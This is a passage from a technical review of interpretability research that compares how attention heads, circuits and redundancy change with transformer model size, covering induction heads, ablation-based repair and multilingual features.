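Several things determine which solution a model learns:

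| Change | Range | Share of two-stage models |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model | 32 to 80 | From all to none |
| More possible numbers | 64 to 512 | From almost none to most |
| Larger starting weights in layer 2 | 0.010 to 0.013 | From 26% to 100% |
| Larger starting weights in layer 1 | 0.010 to 0.012 | From 26% to 0% |

The effect of width is unusually clear because it comes from 70 trained models at each size. But with a single head, widening the model also enlarges the head, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Increasing the number range has the opposite effect to increasing width, which suggests that the important factor is capacity relative to the difficulty of the task.

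Both solutions are perfect on lists of the length used in training, but only the two-stage solution also works on much longer lists. Single-stage models have trouble telling close numbers apart, and numbers drawn from the same range are closer together in a longer list. With numbers up to 256, the average gap between neighbouring values is about 15 in a list of 16 and about 4 in a list of 64. A wider model is more likely to learn the solution that fails on long lists, and its training accuracy doesn't show this. But when the task was to find the smallest number, single-stage models handled longer lists better, so simpler solutions are not always worse.

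Four-layer models with equal starting weights also needed more than one layer. Of 50 such models, some needed two layers, some three and some all four. When the later layers had smaller starting weights, 14 of 50 models could run on the first layer alone.

Spare heads behaved differently from spare layers. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 20 one-layer models with two heads, each large enough to sort by itself. Every model lost most of its accuracy when either head was removed. This rules out full duplication, but the heads might specialise, contribute additively or hold several roles in superposition. Models with up to three heads per layer also needed every head in any layer they used. In models with four or eight heads per layer, removable heads became more common in the second layer. These heads may be idle, as one was in the four-head regression model, or other heads may be able to compensate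 for their removal. The researchers removed heads one at a time, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

Adding a second head to each layer also removed the link between being single-stage and failing on long lists. Models with two heads per layer handled long lists well whether or not they used the second layer.

### Variation between runs of the same size

At the baseline settings, 26% of the sorting models were two-stage. Two models chosen at random would have different algorithms about 38% of the time (2 × 0.26 × 0.74), even with the same size and training data. Finding different algorithms in one small model and one large model would therefore be only weak evidence of an effect of size. The change from all to none across 70 models per width is far stronger evidence, because random variation can't plausibly explain it.

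The number of heads in a circuit also varies in this way. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) trained transformers to follow chains of references, as in "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?". If a position can attend only to positions it already shares some information with, the number of tokens it has gathered information from can at most triple with each layer. A chain of *D* steps then requires at least log₃(2*D*) layers, which is two layers for three steps and three layers for five. A model with fewer layers can't use this kind of algorithm.

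Above the minimum, size determines much less. Muşat trained three models with 12 layers and one head per layer on three-step chains, and traced the circuit in each by studying its attention patterns and ablating heads. Most heads did nothing useful. In all three models, the first useful head linked the two tokens in each pair, much like the previous token heads that induction depends on, but the rest of the circuit differed. Each circuit used four heads, although three would have been enough. For instance, in one model a single head could have replaced the heads in layers 7 and 11. Because training can produce a larger circuit than necessary, a fourth head in a larger model would not by itself show that scale had split a role.

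The search for circuits also adds variation, even within one trained model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reran a standard automated search on the names task and got substantially different circuits after changing only the order in which the search processed the heads within each layer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that changing the inputs can also produce circuits with different parts that are functionally interchangeable, and calls the apparent division of labour "phantom specialization". A fair comparison between sizes therefore needs repeated searches as well as repeated training runs.

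There is less evidence for language models, because repeated training runs are expensive. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes four runs of one small model that share their large-scale organisation but differ in detail. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) looked for heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models trained from different random seeds. These heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, across models, but their location varied considerably between seeds of the same model and more between models.

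## How many heads one role takes in language models

Few groups can afford to train a language model repeatedly, so most evidence on how many heads a role takes comes from comparing models that have already been released. Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and concluded that larger models use more heads for the same role. But a larger model usually has more heads in total, so a role can take more heads without taking a larger share of them.

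### Circuit size across the Pythia models

The study covered the names task and three others. In those three, the model had to choose a pronoun that matches a name, continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32, or choose the verb that agrees with the subject in "The keys on the cabinet".

Tigges and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components affected the answer. They then took the smallest set of connections that met their 80% threshold for faithfulness. A circuit's size is the number of attention heads and MLPs that these connections link.

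Average circuit size across training checkpoints rose with the number of parameters. The correlation was 0.9 for the years task, 0.72 for both names and verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. In an appendix, Tigges and colleagues interpret this as a "diffusion" of roles, in which more heads take on the same role instead of becoming more specialised.

The correlations only weakly support that reading. Between the 160M and 2.8B models, the number of heads rises from 144 to 1,024 and the number of MLPs from 12 to 32. If each circuit took the same share of these components in every model, the correlation between circuit size and parameter count would be about 0.9 across the six models from 70M to 2.8B, given their published shapes. None of the reported correlations is higher, so they don't show that a role takes a growing share of the model.

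With only six models, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the correlation for the years task does. The smallest circuit for the names task comes from the 70M model, which never learns the task. The averages also include checkpoints from before the models could do the tasks, and Tigges and colleagues say that circuits from that stage are generally not meaningful.

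Some of the growth may not involve heads. The reported circuits for pronouns and verb agreement are mostly MLPs with little attention activity, and a deeper model has more MLPs. Even where the number of heads grows, the count can't show whether the added heads duplicate a role, share it additively or specialise.

The evidence that the algorithm stays the same is stronger. For the names task, Tigges and colleagues worked backwards from the output in models from 160M to 2.8B and measured how much of the effect at each step came from the expected classes of head:

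- Name movers and copy suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of all heads' direct effect on the output.
- S-inhibition heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect on the name movers.
- Induction and duplicate token heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect on the S-inhibition heads.

Each figure is a total for all the heads in a class, so it would be the same whether the class had one head or ten. The algorithm can therefore stay the same while its roles spread over more heads.

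The one difference between sizes was that the 160M model's circuit had no duplicate token heads, while the larger models' circuits did. GPT-2 small has the same number of layers and heads as Pythia-160M, but its circuit includes three duplicate token heads, so a model may not need extra capacity to have this second way of detecting the repeated name.

### From GPT-2 Medium to GPT-2 XL

A larger model might also use different heads for the same role in different tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the names task with one in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. The experiments mainly use GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads.

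In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, others use this signal to direct the mover heads, and the mover heads copy the answer. The tasks differ mainly in the middle step. In the names task, S-inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name. In the colours task, "content gatherer" heads signal to them which object the question is about. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits combined, 25 belong to both.

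This count can't be compared with the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's circuit. Merullo and colleagues selected the top 2% of heads at each step, so a model with more heads automatically gets a larger circuit.

GPT-2 Medium gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The S-inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads and one negative mover to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the movers attended less to those colours, as expected from the names circuit. Copying the selected item therefore looks like one general role in this model, covering both names and colours.

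The overlap was smaller in larger versions of GPT-2. In a preliminary check, Merullo and colleagues listed, for each task, the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output. Five heads appeared on both lists in GPT-2 Large, which has 720 heads, and none did in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200. Ten heads are 1.4% of the total in Large but only 0.8% in XL, so a top-ten list is a stricter test in the larger model.

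The change in XL is probably more than a small reshuffling of ranks. Nine of its top ten heads for names are in layers 35 to 42, while eight of its top ten for colours are in layers 21 to 33. But four of those ten heads for names act as movers in both tasks, and a fifth acts as a negative mover in both. XL may have specialised movers for each task, or many movers with the same role, some of which happen to contribute more in one task. Researchers could test this by ablating the leading movers for names and measuring the effect on colours.

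The negative mover in GPT-2 Medium also behaves differently from those in GPT-2 small. The heads in the small model lower the score of the right name, while the one in Medium lowers the score of the wrong name. Merullo and colleagues found that Medium's negative mover had a larger direct effect than any other head, and suggested that the difference between the models might be due to scale. But Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression heads also lower the wrong name's score in the Pythia models, including the 160M one, so a model doesn't need to be larger than GPT-2 small to have heads that do this.

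### Counting induction heads

Induction heads are easier to count than heads with most other roles because the same simple test works in any model. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) gave models 2,000 sequences of random tokens that contained the pattern A B … A. A head counted as an induction head if, at the second A, it attended to B at least 50 times as much as it would if it attended to all positions equally. Xu then ablated all the passing heads to check that the model needed them.

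| Model | Heads in total | Induction heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M (retrained) | 144 | 3–6 | 2.1–4.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | 2.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 2.3% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.2% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 4 | 1.6% |

The range for GPT-2 reflects different thresholds. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them for each token.

Xu concludes that the number of induction heads grows more slowly than the total number of heads. Some comparisons in the table are also consistent with proportional growth. For example, Pythia 410M has 2.7 times as many heads as GPT-2 and between 1.8 and 3.7 times as many induction heads. The two OLMo models have the lowest shares of induction heads, but they also differ from the other models in training data and architecture.

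The two Pythia models are the most informative pair because they were trained on the same data. The 1B model has more than twice as many parameters as the smaller one but a third as many heads, and it has 3 induction heads instead of 11. The number of induction heads may therefore depend more on the total number of heads than on the number of parameters.

Xu also used a looser criterion, measuring how many heads attended to B more than would be expected for a random position. The reported percentages correspond to 26 heads in Pythia 160M, 71 in 410M and 33 in 1B, so the count again rises and falls with the total number of heads. However, this count includes heads that may contribute almost nothing to induction.

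The heads in the 1B model are also four times as large as those in the 410M model. The 1B model's 3 induction heads have 768 dimensions in total, close to the 704 in the 410M model's 11. Induction might therefore need a certain total number of dimensions, however many heads they are split across. But this can't be a general rule, because GPT-2's induction heads have at most 384 dimensions in total.

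The difference between 11 and 3 also depends heavily on the threshold. The next table shows, based on the reported accuracies, how many of the 2,000 sequences each model still completed correctly after Xu removed different numbers of heads.

| Heads removed | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 74 | 81 |
| 2 | 1 | – | – |
| 3 | – | 17 | 5 |
| 6 | – | – | 1 |
| 8 | – | 2 | – |
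| 11 | – | 0 | 0 |

For Pythia 160M, Xu reports only the removal of two heads. In both the 410M and 1B models, 11 heads had to be removed to eliminate every correct answer. If one or two correct answers can remain, removing 8 heads is enough in the 410M model and 6 in the 1B model. The 160M model needed only 2 by that standard, although it has slightly more heads than the 1B model. The sets aren't fully comparable, because Xu chose the two heads in 160M and the three in 410M from a shorter list of candidates.

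The test is also coarse. Even the intact models completed only about 4% of the sequences correctly, and removing 11 heads from the 1B model instead of 6 changed the number of correct answers by only one. When Xu removed random sets of 11 heads from the same layers of that model, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36%, compared with 4.05% for the intact model. The 11-to-3 contrast also comes from only one pair of models and one choice of threshold.

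Previous token heads don't follow the same pattern. At a threshold of 100 times the even share of attention, Xu found 8 in Pythia 1B, 9 in OLMo 1B and 8 in OLMoE, although the last two models each have twice as many heads as the first. Either the number of available heads matters less for this role, or differences between the model families hide its effect.

Xu also reports that 17% to 19% of heads do an identifiable specialised job in GPT-2 124M, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. These percentages are similar partly because Xu examined only the highest-ranked 20.8% of heads in each model (30 of 144 in the two smaller models and 80 of 384 in Pythia 410M), and most of those heads qualified.

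Small differences in head counts can also arise by chance. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter, 128-head model six times on a task of retrieving a code word from earlier in the text. The method identified four to six heads per run, often in different layers.

In one of these runs, removing the four heads individually lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, a total of 37. Removing them together lowered it by 69 points. This suggests that the heads can partly compensate for one another, although accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison.

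### Verb agreement in eleven training runs

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) covers the same two Pythia sizes, using Pythia 1B and ten versions of Pythia 410M trained from different random seeds. It examines how these models make verbs agree with their subjects. In "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a head has to carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb.

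Each head's score is the lower of two measures, necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is how much of the model's preference for the right verb disappears when the head is mean-ablated. Sufficiency is how far the preference shifts towards the other verb when the head's activation is replaced with its activation from a sentence with "key" instead of "keys".

By the end of training, one head in the 1B model scored 67%, and the next scored 14%. Across the ten 410M runs, the leading head scored between 32% and 88%, and in three runs it scored above 67%. The 410M models have three times as many heads, but they don't consistently spread this role more widely. The results vary so much between runs that the difference in induction heads between one 410M model and one 1B model could also be partly due to chance.

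The heads responsible for agreement also change during training. After 2,000 of 143,000 steps, the 1B model already got 99% of the test pairs right, mainly using heads 15.7 and 15.2. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had become the most important. In all ten runs of the 410M model, the three most important heads at step 2,000 were not the same three as at the end, and the top head changed in six of the runs.

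Tigges and colleagues saw similar changes in Pythia-160M. Head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head, 5.9, lost its role while head 11.0 became better at it. Task performance remained stable. Circuits in larger models tended to keep more of their components from one checkpoint to the next.

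The number of neurons involved in agreement changes even more. Yao and colleagues counted how many neurons at the subject's position were needed to account for half of the effect. In the 1B model, the number fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 31 at the end of training. In the eight 410M runs without training instabilities, it fell from 345–766 to 6–58. Training therefore changed this number far more than the difference in model size did. Tigges and colleagues counted whole MLPs, which can hide this change.

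A role can also use only a small part of its own head. Head 13.7 in the 1B model has 256 dimensions, but Yao and colleagues found a single direction that carries nearly all of its agreement signal. Replacing only that direction had a sufficiency of 71%, compared with 68% for replacing the head's whole output. The other 255 dimensions are available for other roles, so the number of heads is a poor measure of how much capacity a role uses, especially when the heads differ in size.

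### Twenty relations in models with up to 70 billion parameters

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) infers the roles of heads in much larger models directly from their weights. Its method, MAPS, multiplies a head's value and output matrices by the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. This gives a table of scores for how strongly the head would promote each output token if it attended to a given input token.

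They used these tables to look for 20 relations, such as country to capital. In the Pythia models, a head counted as implementing this relation if the right capital was among its ten highest-scoring outputs for at least 15% of the countries. For the Llama-3.1 models, which have a larger vocabulary, they used the top 25 outputs. Counts can therefore be compared only within a model family.

| Relation | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B |
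|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 26 | 31 | 5 | 26 |
| Country to language | 24 | 30 | 5 | 28 |
| Copying a name | 27 | 23 | 3 | 14 |
| Adjective to comparative | 27 | 28 | 8 | 25 |
| Verb to past tense | 17 | 28 | 8 | 18 |
| Word to first letter | 13 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Sum over all relations tested | 205 | 250 | 78 | 219 |
| Heads in the model | 1,024 | 1,440 | 1,024 | 5,120 |

The sums count a head once for every relation it implements. Of the 19 relations tested in the Llama models, 17 have more heads in the larger model. But the sum grows by a factor of 2.8, while the total number of heads in the model grows by a factor of 5. In the Pythia models, the sum grows by 22% and the total by 41%. So a typical relation has more heads in the larger model, but they make up a smaller share of the total. Country to capital is an exception in Llama, where about 0.5% of heads implement it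 in both models.

The best head for capitals in the 70B Llama model covers 87% of countries, compared with 49% for the best head in the 8B model. This counts against the larger model having divided the capitals among specialised heads, for example by region, because we might then expect each head to cover fewer countries. However, the researchers analysed the two models slightly differently. They passed the input tokens through the first MLP in the 8B model but not in the 70B model, where skipping this step gave better results.

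Many heads implement several relations. Elhelo and Geva sorted the relations into algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation categories. Heads with relations from more than one category are likely cases of packing, since copying a name and forming a past tense have little in common. These heads made up 38% of the classified heads in GPT-2 XL, 29% in Microsoft's Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in both Llama models.

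Elhelo and Geva conclude that the share generally falls as models grow, except in Llama-3.1 8B, where grouped-query attention may explain the difference. However, both sizes within each family have the same share, so the decline appears only between families, which differ in much more than size.

The weights show what a head would write if it attended to a word, but not how often it does so, so the counts can include heads that can perform a role but rarely do. In GPT-2 small, MAPS found all the name movers and negative name movers that Wang and colleagues had identified, and 25 more heads that perform similar operations. In GPT-2 Medium, it found 46 heads beyond those in earlier circuit studies. These numbers are much larger than Xu's partly because more heads can usually do a job than a model uses in a particular task.

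Ablation confirms that the heads matter as a group. When Elhelo and Geva removed the country-to-capital heads from Pythia 12B, its accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on other tasks barely changed. The effects in the Llama models were often smaller. Since the researchers removed the heads together, the result doesn't show how many of them the model needs.

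## Redundancy and concentration: what removing parts shows

Researchers can find out how many heads a role needs by removing heads until the behaviour breaks down. This count differs from the circuit sizes of Tigges and colleagues, which count the parts that are enough to reproduce a behaviour. Different arrangements of heads can produce the same removal count, so a high count only suggests redundancy, and a low one only suggests that a few heads perform the whole role.

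### Sharing, backups and bottlenecks

As an example with illustrative numbers, suppose a role raises the right answer's logit by 3, and researchers remove heads, starting with those whose removal does the most damage, until at least 80% of that increase is gone.

| Arrangement | Contributions in the intact model | Loss from removing one head | Heads removed for 80% damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three active heads share the role | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 |
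| One active head has two idle backups | 3, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Three active heads depend on one earlier head | 1, 1, 1 | 3, for the earlier head | 1 |

The count is 3 both when heads share the work and when one active head has idle backups. With a bottleneck, the count is 1 even though three heads write the answer.

An idle backup head shows its effect only once the main heads are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proved that tests of single heads in the intact model can fail to distinguish an idle backup from an irrelevant head. Their method therefore ranks heads by how much each head's effect grows when the main heads are removed. In the names task, it ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with about two thirds for the best method that used only the intact model.

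Real backups may already be partly active before the main components are removed. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backup name movers' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, so about a third of that contribution was present before the removal. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group alone.

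Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found a stronger case in the same model. The test measured how much better the model predicts a block of random tokens when the block is repeated. Mean-ablating the main previous token head reduced this gain by 1.9%, and ablating 24 other heads with closely connected weights reduced it by 13.5%. Ablating all 25 together reduced it by 72.9%. The loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.31, while the gain from repetition fell by about 9, so general damage explains little of the result. These heads can compensate for one another, but the experiment doesn't show which of them were active before the ablation.

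### Removal counts in Pythia and Qwen2.5

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues from removal counts that attention design matters more than model size. The study compared three Pythia models, which use ordinary multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, on the names task, induction on random tokens, and completing facts such as "The capital of France is". For each task, Venkatesh counted how many heads had to be zeroed before performance fell by 80%.

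| Model | Names | Induction | Facts this model knows | Facts all models in the family know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

On induction, the two larger Pythia models needed 22 and 28 removals, while the Qwen models needed 2 to 6. Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in a few heads, which could make large models that use it easier to interpret than researchers have assumed.

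Some of the counts are less informative than they look. In Pythia-160M, the count for factual recall includes 135 of the 144 heads, so it doesn't locate recall in any particular part of the model. The induction test found no working induction in this model, but Wang found that repetition reduced its loss on random tokens from 24.6 to 7.3. In the names task, Pythia-1.4B started with a logit difference of only 0.41, so a fall of about 0.33 counted as 80% damage. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured a difference of 4.21 in the same model on other sentences of the same kind.

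The number of removals needed to disrupt factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B is uncertain because the paper's text gives eight and its table gives one. Eight fits better with another of the paper's results. Removing every head in layers 0 and 4 together cut accuracy from about 54% to 12.7%, a relative fall of about 77%, so it is hard to see how removing one head in layer 4 could have caused a fall of 80%. The paper also describes a sudden change between 0.5B and 1.5B, after which a single removal is enough. If the table is right, the count is one at both sizes, and only the location of the most damaging head changes.

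Venkatesh also reports that the number of important heads stays the same on both sets of facts for Qwen but changes for Pythia. However, the two sets overlap much more for Qwen. The facts that all the Qwen models know make up 70% of those the 7B model knows, while the facts that all the Pythia models know make up only 24% of those the 6.9B model knows. In Pythia-160M, where the overlap is 92%, the number of important heads doesn't change either.

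### Shared keys and values

Each removal disables one head in Pythia but a whole group of query heads in Qwen2.5, six in the 1.5B model and seven in the other two. For the names task, the five highest-scoring heads in each Qwen model all belong to one group, presumably because the procedure measured the same damage five times.

A count of 1 in Qwen2.5 therefore means six or seven query heads, more than the two to five heads needed in the Pythia models for the names task. For induction, if the removals worked the same way, two removals in the 0.5B model could have disabled up to 14 query heads, and six in the 7B model up to 42. Pythia's 22 and 28 fall within this range. The apparent concentration in Qwen2.5 could come entirely from counting each group as a single head.

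In both the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models, the heads whose removal does the most damage on names and on facts belong to the same key-value group in layer 0. The two tasks have little in common, so this group may do something that almost any task needs. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) describes a small transformer in which all the layer-0 heads became critical during training, and attributes this to their role in reading the input tokens. Venkatesh also set the heads' outputs to zero instead of replacing them with their mean, which may have added to the damage.

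Removing heads in layer 0 changed Qwen2.5-1.5B's logit difference from 1.37 to −1.03, so the model preferred the wrong name. If it had only lost the ability to tell the names apart, the difference should have been close to zero. Venkatesh found that removing heads in other layers did no comparable harm, which shows that layer 0 is special but not that it contains the circuit for either task. Measuring the loss on ordinary text after the same removal would help to show whether it damages the model more generally. The concern about general damage applies less to the induction results, because the model's heads with high induction scores are mostly in layers 14 to 20.

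The families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training method, as Venkatesh acknowledges. A fair test would need models that match in all of these, and in layers, width and query heads, but differ in the number of key-value heads. Researchers could train several at each of two or more sizes, or convert multi-head models to grouped-query attention, as Ainslie and colleagues did. They would then silence query heads both individually and in groups of equal size:

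- If the grouped-query models broke down after fewer individual removals, grouping would concentrate roles.
- If the designs differed only when researchers zeroed key-value heads, the low counts would reflect shared wiring.
- If they didn't differ at all, the gap between Pythia and Qwen2.5 would probably come from data or training.

Training at several sizes would also show whether grouping has a larger effect than size, which the current comparison can't establish.

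### Repair after similar damage

Removing ten heads can do very different amounts of initial damage to a small model and a large one. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared six Pythia models on the names task after removing retrieval heads whose combined contribution was similar in each model, about 0.8 logits. Retrieval heads attend to the right name and raise its logit.

The rest of the network can offset this loss in several ways. Copy suppression heads normally lower the right name's logit, and they do so less when the prediction they act on is weaker. Other heads and MLPs may contribute more, and the final rescaling of the residual stream may change. Together these account for the fall in the logit difference:

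final fall = removed contribution − released suppression − response of other heads − response of MLPs − effect of rescaling

| Pythia model | Removed contribution | Released suppression | Other heads | MLPs and rescaling | Final fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.04 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
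| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models recovered fully and ended up slightly better at the task. The three larger ones lost more than half of the removed contribution. The 410M model recovered mainly through released suppression, while the 1B and 1.4B models relied on other heads. Suppression lowers the logit difference by about 1.1 in the intact 410M model, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model, so releasing it can restore much more in the smaller model.

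This looks more like a step than a gradual decline, and parameter count may not be the cause. The models that recovered also have fewer layers and fewer heads than the others (128 to 384 heads, compared with 1,024 to 1,440). With one trained model at each size, the study can't separate the effects of these differences or rule out variation between training runs.

The larger models do have backups. Gupta and colleagues selected the heads that responded most to the damage, one in the 1B model and 34 in the 12B model, and held them at their normal output. In the 12B model, this increased the fall by 0.30, although the net response of all the other heads was only 0.07. Some heads probably make the damage worse and cancel part of the repair, but the researchers did not test this.

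The two forms of repair can also replace each other. Holding the 1B model's one responding head at its normal output lowered the result by only 0.10, even though other heads had supplied 1.11 in the original test. When the researchers also held the suppression heads at their normal output, the final fall was 0.82, about as large as the removed contribution. Blocking one form of repair at a time therefore makes each look unimportant.

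The share of the repair attributed to released suppression depends on which heads the researchers labelled as suppressors. They labelled two in every model, so they may have missed some in the larger models, where more heads could be suppressors. The final fall doesn't depend on these labels.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar result when they rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits, as developers do to make models cheaper to run. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, and from 41% in the smallest OPT model to 98% in the largest. Removing half of all heads at random produced no consistent trend with size.

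### The belief that larger models are more redundant

Poor repair in large models seems to conflict with the common belief that they have more redundant parts. But some of the evidence for that belief counts parts that make the output worse, which are not spare copies of useful ones. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removes heads from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to improve its image representations. The share of heads removed rises from 31% in the smallest version to 40% in the largest, which the paper takes as support for greater redundancy.

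Removing a fixed number of heads also tends to do less harm in larger models. When Wang ablated the five strongest induction heads, GPT-2 small lost 60.8% of its gain from repetition, GPT-2 Medium 4.7% and GPT-2 Large 3.6%. Five heads are 3.5% of all heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.7% in GPT-2 Large. The difference was much smaller in Pythia, which lost 60.0% of the gain at 160M parameters and 41.3% at 2.8B. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) ablated heads that help Pythia models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. In the 410M model, the average effect across layers was small, and the best-performing layer showed no systematic effect. The paper suggests that the heads' functions overlap.

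In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether one head can replace another. They removed a head, then scaled the output of another head in the same layer up or down to bring the model's predictions as close as possible to the original. On average, the best substitute undid 27% of the damage in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 44% in Qwen2.5-14B. The larger model offers more candidates, but even when the researchers considered only two per head, the figure rose from 16% in the smaller model to 27% in the larger one.

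They also trained GPT-2-style models that differed in only one respect at a time, apart from the extra heads that came with greater width:

| Change | Damage undone by the best substitute | With two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Width from 576 to 1152 | 19% → 25% | 11% → 13% |
| Layers from 9 to 18 | 24% → 22% | 13% → 13% |
| Heads per layer from 6 to 24, same width and parameters | 20% → 26% | 14% → 14% |

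Widening the model made heads more replaceable, but adding layers did not. Dividing the same parameters among more heads also made them more replaceable, but only because each head had more potential substitutes, not because a typical head was a better substitute.

These results are compatible with the repair study because Chen and colleagues chose the best substitute and scaling for every input, which a damaged network can't do. A large model may therefore contain many possible substitutes and still repair little damage on its own.

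The amount removed matters too. Suppose a role contributes 4 logits, divided equally among 4 heads in a small model and 40 in a large one. The small model repairs 80% of any damage, and the large model repairs none. Removing one head then lowers the role's contribution by 0.2 logits in the small model and 0.1 in the large one, so the large model seems more robust. Removing 1 logit's worth of heads, which is one head in the small model and ten in the large one, lowers it by 0.2 logits in the small model and 1 in the large one.

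### Roles that move between heads

If several heads can perform a role, training may also move the role from one to another. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained small Pythia models after changing how often training used the examples that most affected a particular induction head. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads' induction scores changed by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads' scores rose.

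The researchers suggest that larger models may redistribute roles among more redundant heads, but they call this observation preliminary. The scores measure attention, so they don't show that the strengthened heads took over the causal role. The 14M model also has only 24 heads, so fewer are available to take over.

Roles can also move between heads in very small models. *Start Making Sense(s)* found that in Pythia-14M, ablating head 3.1 impaired the model's handling of ambiguous words earlier in training, while ablating head 3.2 impaired it later. There is good evidence that roles move during training, but not that they move more in larger models. The circuits that Tigges and colleagues traced were instead more stable in larger models.

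### Near-identical layers in vision networks

Redundancy can also extend across whole layers. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained image classifiers called ResNets with different depths and widths. To compare two layers, they measured whether the same pairs of images had similar representations in both. In very deep or very wide networks, long runs of layers had nearly identical representations.

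Capacity relative to the amount of training data seemed to matter more than absolute size. When the researchers kept the architecture the same and reduced the data, narrower networks also developed these runs of similar layers. In each run, a single direction accounted for most of the variation in the activations, and the layers passed it on almost unchanged. Removing this direction from the comparison nearly eliminated the similarity between the layers.

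Nguyen and colleagues then deleted blocks of layers one after another but kept the connections that bypass them. Deleting blocks from a run of similar layers barely affected accuracy. Classifiers trained on each layer's activations also improved little within these runs, so the layers probably add little rather than each repeating an essential computation.

More recent work doesn't establish whether extra depth has the same effect in transformers. Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting models varied in how many of their layers they needed. Chen and colleagues' substitution test compares only heads in the same layer, so it can't detect redundancy between layers.

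The runs of similar layers also limit what researchers can transfer from one vision network to another. Layers outside these runs had similar representations across separately trained networks, including between wide and deep ones. Within the runs, the representations were specific to each trained network, even when the architecture was the same.

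## When larger models replace several mechanisms with one

A larger model has room for more separate roles, but the extra capacity may also allow abstraction, in which one general role replaces several narrow ones. The best-known evidence for this comes from multilingual models.

### "The opposite of small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features led to its answers.

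The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a learned dictionary that replaces a model's MLP neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Haiku's dictionary had 30 million features. By holding the attention patterns fixed, the researchers could calculate how strongly each feature affected other features and the answer.

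In all three languages, features for "small" and for antonyms activated features for "large". Other features tracked the language of the prompt and determined which word for "large" the model produced. Of the 27 features that the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified circuit for every language.

The researchers then replaced one part of the computation at a time:

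| Part replaced | Features inserted | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Synonym features from an English prompt, instead of antonym features | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Concept | Heat features from an English prompt about "hot", instead of size features | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Features that identify another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

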